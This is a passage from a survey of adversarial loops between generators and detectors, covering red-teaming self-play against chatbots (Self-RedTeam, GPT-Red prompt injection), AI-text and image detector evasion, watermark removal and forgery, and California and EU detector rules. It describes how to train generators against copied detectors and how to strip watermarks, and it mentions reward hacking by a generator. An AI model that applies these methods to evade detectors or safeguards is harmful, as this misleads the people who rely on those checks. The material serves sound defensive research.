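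RADAR detected its own paraphraser's output more easily than GPT-3.5 Turbo's, even though only the paraphraser had been trained to fool it. RADAR had been trained on thousands of the paraphraser's texts, so testing a defence against the attacker used in training can make it look stronger than it is. Hu and colleagues did not train a new paraphraser against the finished detector, so their results do not show how long the gain would last against an attacker who did.

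The paraphraser also improved. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated its rewrites above those of the untrained version, and the trained paraphraser scored higher on a standard paraphrasing test.

RADAR had mixed results in later tests. It held up best in the news experiments by Pedrotti and colleagues, but it caught few of the AI texts that Cheng and colleagues used, even before any attack.

### Diminishing returns for an image detector

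Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Detectors Fail*, measured what each extra round adds. Their method, PROBE, fine-tunes a small set of added weights in an image generator to minimise

loss = −log(1 − s) + λ × (perceptual difference from the original generator's image)

where s is the detector's probability that the image is fake. The first term is the one that Cui and colleagues used to train their vocoder, and the second keeps the pictures realistic. The team saved the 20,000 images that the generator produced along the way and fine-tuned the detector on them, together with real photographs and the original training images.

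Across seven benchmarks, retraining raised the balanced accuracy of a detector built on the image network ResNet-50 from 63.5% to 78.1%, a gain of 14.6 points. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images passed, so guessing scores 50%. The team then steered the generator against the updated detector and retrained the detector again. This second round added 1.3 points, and a third added 0.7.

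Most of the first gain came from the choice of images rather than their number. On five of the benchmarks, training on extra images from the unmodified generator added 4.6 points, while training on PROBE's images added 13.1. Realism also mattered, as the seven-benchmark average reached only 74.7% without the perceptual term.

Cao and colleagues conclude that one round exposes most of the detector's important weaknesses. The detector may also have learned all it could from a single generator in that round. When they ran one round with the same total number of images, but from three generators, balanced accuracy reached 80.2%, about as high as after three rounds with one generator.

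The retrained ResNet-50 detector still failed on some generators. On images from BigGAN, an older model that leaves a distinctive grid pattern, it scored 50.0% before retraining and 49.4% after, which is no better than guessing. A larger detector did much better on BigGAN after the same retraining.

All seven benchmarks contain images from generators that nobody had trained to evade the detector. The experiment shows that the loop can help a detector recognise unfamiliar generators, but not how the updated detector would fare against a new attack. The small gains in later rounds therefore do not mean that attackers had run out of ways to evade detection.

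### Changes that survive retraining

Galat and Rizoiu (2026) came closer to testing that with text in *UTS at ELOQUENT 2026 Voight-Kampff*. They entered the same competition as SHADE and took the top five places using prompts and selection, without training a generator. They also retrained detectors to see which evasion methods would still work.

They began with the methods that had won in 2025, which made fairly superficial changes to wording and grammar. Four language models wrote 1,320 texts, some plain and some disguised with these methods. Before retraining, a RoBERTa detector misclassified as human between 57% and 99% of the texts disguised by the winning method, depending on which model wrote them. A larger RoBERTa detector trained on the new texts made this error at most 2.5% of the time.

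Then they had Claude Opus 4.7 write in a very different general style of English. The table shows how often the retrained detector mistook the results for human writing.

| Change to the text | Retrained on the 2025 methods | Also given human texts in a similar register |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial changes | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| Change of register | 64.0% | 65.7% |
| Change of register, stronger version | 79.8% | 84.6% |

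Galat and Rizoiu had expected the human texts to lower the last figure to 20% or less. They suggest that the extra texts widened the range of writing the detector accepts as human without teaching it to tell human from AI writing within that range.

That explanation is plausible, because the detector had no AI texts in the new register to learn from. The experiment shows that retraining on old attacks does not protect against a very different one, and that adding human examples alone does not help. Nobody had collected the outputs that got through, labelled them and trained the detector on them, so the experiment leaves open whether doing so would let it catch the new attack. Galat and Rizoiu published their prompts and detectors partly so that others could try this.

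Retraining may also have weakened the detector on plain AI texts, which the paper does not discuss. The paper's table gives the difference between disguised and plain texts, and subtraction shows that the retrained detector misclassified roughly half to three-quarters of the plain ones as human. Three detectors trained only on the competition's 2025 data caught most of the texts in the new register, including an average of 81% of the stronger version, but missed other texts that the retrained detector caught. Using both kinds together would catch many texts that one kind alone would miss, though a separate change of narrative form evaded the retrained detector 65% of the time and the other three at least 97% of the time. These results come from only 20 topics.

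### Updating a critic to improve the generator

The person who retrains the detector may be doing it to improve the generator. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Image as Its Own Reward* to make an image generator's pictures more attractive, and called their method Adv-GRPO. In the detector's role they used PickScore, a model that predicts which pictures people prefer.

The generator trains with GRPO on the critic's scores. The critic also scores a set of high-quality reference images. If the generator's images score higher on average than the references, the software treats this as a sign of reward hacking and trains the critic to rank the references higher.

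With a frozen critic, training raised the average PickScore from 21.70 to 22.82. With an updated critic, the score reached almost the same level, 22.78, but human judges preferred the image quality of the generator trained this way in 70% of comparisons. Adding a KL penalty to the frozen critic kept the score to 21.84, so it also prevented most of the learning. Updating the critic let the generator keep improving while reducing the reward it could gain from one exploit. It did not remove PickScore's bias entirely, since the trained generator's image quality was still somewhat lower than the original model's.

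The reference images came from another AI system, Qwen-Image, so the critic was learning to tell two generators apart rather than to tell photographs from fakes. Mao and colleagues tested the pictures for quality, not for whether they could evade a detector. An attacker with a copy of a content detector could use the same procedure with real photographs as references. The attacker would hold the updated detector, so the original owner would not benefit from it.

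### Self-play between language models

In self-play, a chatbot replaces the detector, and developers train it to resist attacks instead of recognising them. Active Attacks fine-tuned the chatbot at intervals. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, which uses a single model as both attacker and chatbot and updates both roles continuously.

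The attacker rewrites requests, half of them harmful and half harmless, and the defender answers them. A separate model, WildGuard, then classifies the rewritten request and the answer as harmful or harmless, and the answer as a refusal or not. The defender earns one reward for a harmless answer and another for refusing a harmful request or answering a harmless one, so it can't win by refusing everything. The attacker gets the opposite of both rewards, so it can also win by provoking an unnecessary refusal. A smaller reward encourages the attacker to keep the original intent of each request.

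The researchers prove that the defender answers every prompt safely if such a game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that one side's gain is always the other's loss and that the defender always gets a reward of zero for refusing. Suppose some prompt still drew a harmful answer, which gave the defender a negative reward. The attacker would send that prompt every time, and the defender would then do better by refusing it, so the game would not be at equilibrium.

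The guarantee covers only harm the judge can recognise. If WildGuard mistakes a harmful answer for a safe one, the reward does not train the defender to change it. The rewards used in practice also do not fully meet the proof's assumptions, and the researchers acknowledge that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach.

One set of disguised harmful requests succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model 74.2% of the time before training, 50.5% after training on a fixed set of attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On another set, self-play did no better than training on the fixed attacks. An attack system that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time against the three Qwen models trained with self-play.

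Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, give less favourable figures for Self-RedTeam. In their comparison, it lowered attack success on a 7-billion-parameter model only from 18.8% to 16.8% on one benchmark, and made the model refuse many more harmless requests. They took these numbers from a paper about a competing method, and that paper may have tested a different version of Self-RedTeam.

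Experiments at Microsoft used separate models for attacker and defender and updated them in turn. Training with a stronger attacker produced a stronger defender. On one set of disguised requests, attacks succeeded 85.9% of the time before the defender was trained, 31.7% after it trained with a 7-billion-parameter attacker, and 21.2% after it trained with a 14-billion-parameter one. The attackers had first trained alone, because blocking weak attacks is easier than inventing good ones, so an untrained attacker soon has nothing to learn from.

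The attacker's methods nevertheless became less varied during training. Bullwinkel and colleagues suspect this is why a set of familiar jailbreaks from outside the training still worked 24.0% of the time against their better defender. Self-RedTeam's attacker stayed more varied. No tactic made up more than 30% of its attacks, whereas an attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic 86.3% of the time.

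### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI described a much larger version of the loop. *GPT-Red* is an attacker that trains alongside a group of defenders. The training mostly covers prompt injection, with the attack placed either in material that a chatbot reads or directly in the user's messages. OpenAI built the training tasks from ordinary tasks it already used to train its models, such as browsing, handling email and writing code.

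At each step, the software chooses a task, a defender, a goal for the attacker and a place where an outsider could plausibly insert text or an image. The attacker can test drafts on the defender before submitting a final one. The attacker earns a reward if the attack achieves the goal, and the defender earns one for ignoring the attack and finishing the user's task.

An attacker could cheat by changing something a real outsider could not reach. The rules therefore let it change only a single tool result or a few unprivileged files. Programs and language models check each submission, and an invalid attack gets no reward. In the smaller set of tasks about harmful requests, the checks also reject implausible conversations, as well as prompts that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for it in another form.

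Success is defined differently for each task. A program can check whether the defender revealed a secret number or broke a required format. In other tasks, success means that a planted instruction led to a particular action. Only the harmful-request tasks use a rubric to score how harmful the reply is. A general harm classifier would therefore help little with most of this training, as in Beutel and colleagues' prompt-injection test.

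OpenAI started from GPT-5.5 and used about as much computing power as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. It calls this the largest documented safety training run. In early trials with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. With several defenders, it learned to look for each one's weaknesses, and attacks that worked on one did not always work on the others.

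The trained attacker did well outside its training tasks. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it found more successful attacks than the human competitors had. It also manipulated a real vending-machine business run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office, and achieved all three goals it was given.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. For one test, it sorted a collection of attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and held out the stronger half. It also held out whole datasets and all coding tasks. GPT-5.6 resisted more than half of the attacks in each of these groups, and 89% in the best case. When OpenAI reran the human competitors' attacks, none really succeeded.

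When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in the competition scenarios, it succeeded less than 4% of the time. The test was demanding in some respects, because GPT-Red could practise on the model and OpenAI had switched off the other protections around it. But GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, as RADAR had trained on its own paraphraser's texts, so a new attacker trained against the finished GPT-5.6 would be a harder test.

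### Does the defender gain by moving first?

A developer can run dozens of rounds before release, while outsiders can begin only when they get access to the finished product. Developers might therefore gain more from the loop than attackers do. This advantage would come from the extra practice. Moving first doesn't itself help, because in a zero-sum game the opponent can choose the best reply to a fixed strategy that is revealed first. The practice can outweigh that handicap only if the developer sees attacks comparable to the real ones, retrains quickly and avoids raising too many false alarms.

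Seeing comparable attacks is the hardest of these. Retraining on last year's methods did not help against Galat and Rizoiu's change of register, and steering one image generator did not prepare a small detector for BigGAN. Chatbot developers are better placed than detector developers because they control the model under attack and the tools it can use, so they can simulate many of the ways it could be attacked. Detector developers have to prepare for generators that other companies have not built yet.

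Speed is less of an obstacle. For the ResNet-50 detector, a round of PROBE took 31 hours on one GPU, mostly to generate images. Self-RedTeam trained an 8-billion-parameter model in about three and a half hours. OpenAI's run took far more compute, but the company had been using earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2, so each new model could start from the previous round's results. Carlini and Farid pointed out that even a quick update comes too late for a fake that people have already seen.

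False alarms limit these defences, because a defender can always block more attacks by blocking more of everything. The Self-RedTeam paper tested another defence, LLM-LAT, which stopped nearly all harmful answers from a Llama model but also cut the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. Milder versions of the problem are common. Bullwinkel and colleagues' safest defender answered 88.8% of one set of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, down from 99.2%, although it did nearly as well as before on another set.

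The published results for retrained content detectors don't rule out a serious false-positive problem. Galat and Rizoiu report that their retrained detector wrongly flags up to 4% of human texts, which they describe as a small drawback. At a school with 1,000 honest essays, that could mean up to 40 false accusations. Cao and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which combines false positives with missed AI texts, so a gain could hide a rise in false positives.

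The argument is therefore stronger for a chatbot that its developer trains and hosts than for a general detector of AI content. GPT-5.6 is the best evidence for the argument, but the published tests used either attacks from before the model's release or the attacker that helped train it.

### Old copies and leaked attackers

A developer who has released a detector's weights cannot recall them. Researchers were still using OpenAI's 2019 detector for rewards or guidance in evasion experiments between 2024 and 2026. Anyone who keeps using an old copy also doesn't benefit from retraining. OpenAI found a similar problem with chatbots when it replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training on models that had not taken part in that training. The attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earlier GPT-5 models.

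An attacker who optimises against an old version of a detector may be misled about what will fool the retrained one. In Galat and Rizoiu's experiment, nearly all the texts that had fooled the original detector failed against the retrained one. But an attacker who can get scores from the new version can train again on those scores.

The loop also leaves the developer with a trained attacker, which would be dangerous if it leaked. RADAR's paraphraser was meant only to improve a detector, but the word-rank test usually scored its rewrites as more human than real human writing. Bullwinkel and colleagues' best attacker, trained against GPT-4.1, succeeded in 82% to 93% of its attempts against three other companies' models it had never encountered. GPT-Red can find working attacks on every earlier GPT-5 model, and a thief could use it without paying to train it.

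Keeping the attacker secret protects less when others can build one cheaply. Bullwinkel and colleagues used models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and an ordinary commercial model served as both target and judge. A leak would matter most for an attacker like GPT-Red, which few groups could afford to reproduce, and for older models that people still use after the developer has turned to newer ones.

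## How access limits and secret keys change the loop

An owner who keeps a detector's weights private and runs it on their own servers can choose how much each output reveals and how many queries each user can make.

### From weights to verdicts

An attacker who has the weights can run unlimited queries that nobody else sees and, for images and sound, can also get gradients. An attacker who has only scores can still compare a generator's outputs, which is enough for DPO or GRPO.

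A yes/no verdict ranks two outputs only if one passes and the other fails, so GRPO can learn only from groups that contain both verdicts. If a share q of the outputs pass, a group of eight contains both with probability

1 − q⁸ − (1 − q)⁸

This is 8% when one output in a hundred passes, 57% when one in ten passes, and 99% when half do. Verdicts are therefore a poor reward while the detector catches nearly every output, but they become a good one as more outputs pass. Withholding scores mainly stops attackers who have no other way to get a generator that sometimes passes.

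An attacker can also turn verdicts into a rough score by submitting many slightly altered versions of a text and measuring the share that pass. A hundred versions would measure that share to within about 10 percentage points, but would take a hundred times as many queries. A chatbot's owner cannot withhold verdicts altogether, because each request that the safeguard classifier visibly blocks reveals one.

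### Copying a detector through its answers

SHADE's surrogate was a separate detector that might not have behaved like the competition's. An attacker who can query the target can instead train a surrogate on the target's outputs, so that it also copies the target's mistakes. The attacker can then get unlimited scores from the surrogate, and the target's owner can't see or stop this.

In *Practical Attacks on AI Text Classifiers with RL*, the blogger trentmkelly trained a small model to predict the scores of ZeroGPT, a commercial text detector whose website offered unlimited free scans. The training data consisted of ZeroGPT's scores for about 101,000 human essays and 55,000 AI essays. The model's predictions accounted for about 82% of the variation in those scores (R² = 0.816). This figure was measured on the training essays, so it probably overstates the model's accuracy on new ones.

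The blogger then used GRPO to train a language model against the copy. The model first learned to write very short texts. After the blogger added rewards for length and structure, it settled on a stilted, formulaic style, which the copy often misjudged. The copy's highest and lowest scores were still fairly accurate, which was enough to train the model to evade the real ZeroGPT. ZeroGPT passed 8,017 of the finished model's 8,080 essays, but it was a fairly weak target, since changing the prompt alone had lowered its detection rate from 99.3% to 69.1%.

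Pangram was much more accurate, with 11 mistakes on 96,468 essays, and nearly all its scores were close to 0% or 100%. When trentmkelly used those scores as the reward, training stalled because the outputs in a group all scored about the same. Another run trained against the ZeroGPT copy for about 300 steps before adding Pangram's scores. This run worked, and 89.3% of 4,767 essays scored below 50% AI. The first attempt lasted only a few dozen steps, so a longer one might also have succeeded. All the training, including failed runs, cost about $80.

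This is one person's account, and nobody else checked the quality of the essays. The AI essays used to test Pangram came from models released in 2024 and 2025, so the detector was probably older than Pangram 4. The experiment still shows why coarse scores may protect a detector less than they seem to. Training against a weaker detector can improve a generator until the stronger detector's scores begin to vary.

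### Limits, identity checks and hidden detectors

A query limit works best against attacks that search for a new way to disguise each text. Gu and colleagues found that Charmer, which changes individual characters, needed an average of 18,827 queries per text, and TextFooler, which swaps in synonyms, needed 2,914. Their own paraphraser needed none after training, except for an optional polishing step.

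A limit of 100 queries a day would make the two search attacks impractical. It would only delay an attacker who trains a generator, since Nicks and colleagues needed fewer than 10,000 scored texts to beat OpenAI's detector. Collecting those scores would take up to 100 days with one account, or one day with 100 accounts. The limit therefore depends on identity checks to stop an attacker from opening many accounts. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) recommends query limits and identity checks for public detectors but does not measure how much they slow an attack on one.

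An owner who hosts the detector can also search its logs for training runs and retrain it on the submitted texts. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned detectors on their paraphraser's output, the attack's success rate fell from 92% to nearly zero, but accuracy on ordinary texts fell by an average of 18.7%. Privacy protections can make this defence impossible. *VOW* (2026) describes a way to check for a watermark without showing the text to the detection service, and acknowledges that the service then cannot spot a suspicious series of related queries.

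Another defence is to keep some detectors secret. In tests by Gu and colleagues, paraphrasers trained against either of two RoBERTa-based classifiers also got past Binoculars, which measures how predictable text is, but a paraphraser trained against Binoculars did not get past the classifiers. A hidden detector therefore protects best if it works differently from the ones an attacker can query. Combining several detectors into one public verdict protects less because the attacker can train on that verdict, so at least one detector has to stay hidden.

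### How queries expose a watermark

A watermark detector's verdict depends on a secret key. In the word-list watermark that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), the key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into green and red words. The generator favours green ones. The detector uses the key to recreate the lists, counts the green words and computes

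z = (g − γn) / √(nγ(1 − γ))

Here n is the number of words, g is the number of green words, and γ is the share that would be green by chance. A high z means the text has far more green words than chance would explain.

Suppose, for simplicity, that a single list covers the whole text and that half of all words are green. An unmarked text of 200 words would have about 100 green words. A watermarked one might have 150, which gives a z of 7.1. If the detector flags texts with a z of 4 or more, the attacker has to cut the count from 150 to 128.

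An attacker without access to the detector cannot tell which words are green. Three-quarters of the words they replace will be green, but half the replacements will be too, so each change removes only a quarter of a green word on average, and they would need to replace about 88 words. An attacker who sees the score can undo every change that fails to lower it, and would end up with only 22 replaced words after about 63 queries. The same attacker could forge the mark by starting with their own text and keeping the changes that raise the score.

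A yes/no verdict tells the attacker when to stop editing, and it can also reveal which words are green. If a text has exactly 129 green words, replacing a green word with a red one changes the verdict, while any other replacement leaves it the same. By testing many replacements on such a borderline text, an attacker can identify the green words. This problem is older than language models. According to *VOW*, Linnartz and van Dijk analysed how much information repeated yes/no answers leak, and Kalker and colleagues estimated a secret watermark pattern from a detector's behaviour. When the lists depend on the preceding word, the attacker has far more to learn, but a score still shows whether a particular edit helped.

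### What the attacks achieve

Pang and colleagues attacked three text watermarks using detectors that returned a confidence score. As a language model wrote each text, the attack compared the scores of several possible next tokens. It removed watermarks 96% to 100% of the time and forged them 85% to 98% of the time, with at most three queries per token, or 600 for a 200-token text.

In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) measured how much of an attacker's success depends on the detector. The table shows success rates against the word-list watermark at a false positive rate of 0.1%. For forgery, the attacker starts with a human-written text.

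| Attack | No detector | Yes/no verdict | Score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal by paraphrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Removal by changing up to 10% of words | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Forgery by paraphrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Forgery by changing up to 10% of words | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |

Paraphrasing removed the watermark nine times in ten without any detector, so access to one could add little. Forgery hardly ever worked without token scores. Small edits were more effective against Gumbel-max, another common watermark. With token scores, changing up to 10% of the words removed that watermark 72.2% of the time and forged it 56.3% of the time. When the detector gave only a verdict, neither rate exceeded 1.6%. A single score for the whole text is almost as useful as token scores, because the attacker can change one token and see how the score changes.

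The figures for verdicts may be too low, because Milis and colleagues mainly used the verdict as a signal to stop editing and did not test an attacker who learns the lists from borderline texts.

An attacker may also be able to train a generator to remove watermarks without querying the real detector. Milis and colleagues describe work by Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, who watermarked texts with their own key and used DPO to train paraphrasers to remove the mark. The paraphrasers got past every watermark tested, including ones they weren't trained on, with negligible loss of quality. This kind of surrogate only needs to use a watermark similar to the target's, and doesn't have to reproduce the target detector's outputs.

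### Noise and split keys

An owner can add random noise to the scores to hide the effect of a single word. If the noise were different each time, an attacker could submit the same text repeatedly and average out the noise. Pang and colleagues therefore calculated the noise from the text and a secret key, so that the same text always gets the same score. For the word-list watermark, this lowered forgery success from 98% to zero, while the detector's accuracy fell only from 98.2% to 97.2%. The noise helped less against removal, because choosing words almost at random often removes the watermark anyway.

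The result may not apply to a generator in training. The forgery attack compares texts that differ by one word, whereas training averages over thousands of different texts, each with its own noise. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 and one writing style scores 0.05 lower than another on average. With 1,000 texts in each style, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.009, so the 0.05 gap would be easy to detect. Pang and colleagues did not test their noise against a trained generator.

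Milis and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose a watermark with two keys, one of which the generator picks at random for each token. The developer publishes a detector for one key and keeps the other secret. Ordinary watermarked text scores about equally on both, but edits guided by the public detector mostly change the public score. The developer can spot tampering by comparing the two scores.

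The comparison caught most attackers who pushed the public score too far, but careful attackers did better by stopping sooner. With access to the public detector's token scores, they got past both private tests in 44.7% of forgery attempts. They also removed the mark in 98.7% of paraphrasing attempts, compared with 80.7% without a detector. When they saw only a verdict, they removed the mark about as often as attackers with no detector. With the split, publishing a verdict is fairly safe against these attacks, but publishing a score is not.

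### Watermarks that anyone can check

Cryptographers have looked for watermarks whose detectors provably don't help attackers. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to hide a digital signature in generated text. The generator writes an opening block, and the software uses a secret key to sign the block's hash (a short fingerprint). To hide each bit of the signature, the generator resamples the next block until that block's hash matches the bit. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the secret key can make one.

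If the signature scheme is secure, an attacker with the public key cannot produce a text that passes without copying a long run of tokens from a watermarked one. If every block is also unpredictable, meaning that no continuation has a probability above a very small limit, no one without the public key can distinguish watermarked text from the model's normal output.

The mark is much easier to remove than to forge. It is guaranteed to survive only if an edited text keeps a long unbroken run of tokens. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) gives the required length as 2ℓ(1 + s), where ℓ is the number of tokens in a block and s is the number of bits in the signature. With 10-token blocks and a 300-bit signature, this is 6,020 tokens. An attacker can break up such a run with scattered edits, without a detector.

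*An Unforgeable Publicly Verifiable Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) makes a similar tradeoff using neural networks. Its watermark is designed to be hard to forge even when the detector is public, but according to the paper, anyone with the detector could easily remove the mark by trial and error.

### Detectors whose answers reveal nothing new

*Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, 2024) describes a watermark designed to resist removal as well. It replaces the random numbers that a language model uses to choose its words with a codeword, a string of bits that looks random but follows hidden rules. For each rule, the secret key lists a small set of positions whose bits usually add up to an even number. Each word choice depends partly on the codeword, so the detector can recover a noisy copy of it from the text and count how many rules hold. About half the rules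 would hold for unrelated text.

The codewords look random only if certain problems are hard to solve. One is learning parity with noise (LPN), which is finding a hidden rule about sums of bits from examples that contain errors. Christ and Gunn assume either that LPN is hard even for attackers who can run about 2^√n steps, where n is the problem size, or that LPN and a related problem, planted XOR, are both hard for any attacker with a practical (polynomial) running time. Their text watermark survives cropping and a fixed share of random substitutions and deletions, but an attacker who has studied the detector's answers does not make changes at random.

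In *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes*, Alrabiah, Ananth and colleagues (2024) address such an attacker. They imagine an ideal detector that keeps a list of every codeword it has issued and accepts a string only if it differs from one of them in less than a fraction δ of its positions. Anyone with the codewords could predict its answers by counting differences. For any δ below one quarter, they construct a code with a real detector that an attacker cannot distinguish from the ideal one, even after many queries. The proof assumes that the key stays secret, that the attacker has limited computing power and that LPN is hard in the first, stronger sense.

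The limit must be sharp because an ordinary detector accepts some strings beyond it, and the key determines which ones. This is the same kind of leak as in the text with 129 green words. Alrabiah and colleagues prevent it by hiding a random seed in each codeword. The detector can use the seed to rebuild the original codeword and count the differences exactly.

The theorem covers only substitutions, but inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it. The theorem's limit also applies to the bits of the codeword rather than to words, and the detector makes errors in recovering those bits even from unedited text, which count toward the limit. The result suits images better because the software can convert an image to a fixed-length list of numbers, where edits change entries without moving them.

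*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (Lin, Shahabi and Song, 2026) extends the idea to a public key. A text passes if and only if it is close to part of an output the attacker has received, even when the attacker can run the detector freely. The scheme also covers only substitutions, and it needs secure signatures, sufficiently unpredictable text and a special hash that shows whether two strings are close.

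A small edit can change a text's meaning. Pang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to make watermarked texts false by changing fewer than three words, and the detector still identified 94% of the results as watermarked. Any watermark that survives small edits has this weakness. Lin and colleagues' scheme can also recover the original passage, so a reader could see the changes.

*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (Christ, Golowich and colleagues, 2025) also covers insertions and deletions. Its watermark survives a fixed share of edits of any kind, even if the attacker has the detection key and unlimited computing power. The proof that the watermark is undetectable without the key relies on a new assumption, the permuted codes conjecture. Under this conjecture, secretly shuffling a codeword's positions, relabelling the symbols at each position and adding errors makes the codeword look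 random.

The guaranteed share of edits may be very small. It grows roughly as α⁷, where α is the number of bits of unpredictability in each token, so halving α divides the share by about 128. The guarantee covers only removal, and someone with the detection key might be able to forge the mark. Christ and colleagues add that practical systems can be weaker than the theory suggests. In one image watermark, each hidden rule involves only three positions, so an attacker can find the key by trying every combination of three.

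### What an optimizer could learn

An attacker who trains their own unwatermarked generator against an ideal watermark detector learns nothing, because the detector gives the same answer for every output. If they train a paraphraser to remove someone else's watermark, the reward changes only when a paraphrase differs enough from the original, so they could get almost the same information from a program that counts edits. A detector can therefore be open to queries and still give an optimizer almost no useful information. However, the proofs cover only limited edits, and if scores or keys are published, how much an optimizer can learn depends on the details of the scheme.

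Ordinary AI-text detectors cannot have this property because they have to classify new texts by how they are written. Answers that separate human from AI writing well enough to be useful also reveal which of a generator's outputs look more human.

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker who is free to rewrite the whole text can remove any watermark without the key or any queries to the detector. The attacker needs a way to judge whether a new version is as good as the old one, and a way to make small random changes that often preserve quality and, when repeated, soon lead to a wide range of good answers. The attack keeps making changes and rejects any that lower the quality. Since a watermark with few false positives can mark only a small share of all good answers, the text eventually loses the mark.

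The second condition fails if a question has only one good answer, but then a watermark can't be embedded either. In a test on the word-list watermark, the attack lowered the average z-score from 6.2 to 1.6, and GPT-4 rated the successful rewrites only slightly below the originals. The rewrites did not have to keep the original meaning, which would be a problem for someone who has to preserve particular facts, though not for a student who needs any good essay on a topic.

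## Decisions to publish or withhold detectors

Restricting access to a detector protects it partly because fewer people can use it. If anyone can use a detector, journalists can check a suspicious photograph, platforms can screen uploads, and a student accused of cheating can test the essay. Researchers can also find the detector's faults. Carlini and Farid were able to trace one image detector's weakness to a likely compression pattern because its developers had released the detector. Attackers get the same access and can train against any scores or weights that are available.

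In 2026, new rules in California and the European Union took part of this decision away from companies that build generators. The rules mainly cover tools that detect marks a company has put in its own output, such as watermarks and signed metadata (information attached to a file). They don't require anyone to publish a detector that classifies unmarked items by their style or pixels.

### California's law

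The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, required companies whose generators had more than a million monthly users to offer a free public "AI detection tool". The tool had to let people check whether the company's own generator had created or altered an image, video or recording. It did not have to handle text or recognise other companies' output. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed the Act's start from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

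The Act allowed a company to set reasonable limits on access to the tool to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generator. It was unclear whether a company could shut out someone who used the tool to practise removing watermarks, because that threatens the watermark but not obviously the generator.

A further amendment, SB 1000, took effect on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, which CalMatters (2026) reproduces, renames the tool a "disclosure verification tool" and drops the threshold of a million users. It also lets companies limit access to prevent "misuse of the tool for malicious purposes". They can probably limit access for a person who trains a watermark remover for fraud. The law does not define "malicious", so it is less clear how they may treat a researcher who runs the same experiment. Companies may now also send users to a suitable tool run by someone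 else, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

The bill's author, Senator Becker, conceded in a statement to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) that some marking methods could not yet withstand adversarial attacks.

SB 1000 also makes attackers harder to identify, because a company can't demand more personal information from the tool's users than it strictly needs to comply with the law. It is unclear whether an identity check to stop one person from opening many accounts would count as strictly necessary. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation.

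From January 1, 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users will also have to look for standard provenance data (information about an item's origin) in the content they distribute, and show users what they find. Many people will then be able to check content without using the generator company's tool.

### The EU's rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate, and to make the output detectable as artificial. It has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission says systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker.

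The article does not specify who must be able to run the detector. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, is much more detailed. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must find another way to show that they comply with Article 50. The Commission reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the companies that have signed the section on marking and detection.

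| | California, after SB 1000 | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Images, video and audio | The same, plus text longer than 200 tokens |
| Who can use the tool | The public | The public, if the public may encounter the content |
| Price | Free | Free, though companies with under a million monthly users may charge heavy users if the tool is costly to run |
| Allowance for security | Reasonable limits to protect the generator or prevent malicious misuse | Protected access where open access could compromise the marks; rate limits encouraged |
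| Detectors with restricted access | No separate category | Companies may restrict text-watermark and forensic detectors to verified experts |

The code defines a forensic detector as one that looks for signs of AI generation after someone has stripped the marks. This kind of detector would be the most useful as a discriminator. The code makes it optional because its authors thought no existing method met the required standard. A company can therefore comply without building one, or build one and keep it from the public.

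The code gives a different reason for restricting detectors of text watermarks: their results may mislead people who don't know how to interpret them. The restriction also keeps out casual attackers, but it has to end once more reliable methods become standard. Companies may therefore have to open these detectors to the public at about the time the detectors become worth attacking.

Journalists, researchers, schools and several other groups must get free access with no limit on the number of requests. An attacker who passes as a researcher could avoid any limit that applies to other users. The code requires access controls for the restricted detectors, but how well these keep attackers out depends largely on how carefully a company checks applicants.

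Another rule protects users' privacy but somewhat weakens security. A company that receives content for checking must delete it immediately afterwards, but may briefly keep minimal records, such as traffic logs, to prevent abuse. The company could still notice that one account had sent 50,000 requests, but could not save the submissions and retrain the detector on them.

### OpenAI's changes of course

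In 2023, OpenAI offered a text classifier to anyone through a web page. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, OpenAI (2024) said it did so because teachers and others had asked for help and other detectors were circulating without clear statements of their limits. It withdrew the classifier in July 2023, citing its low accuracy and the risk that people might rely on it for serious decisions despite the warnings, but did not mention attackers as a reason.

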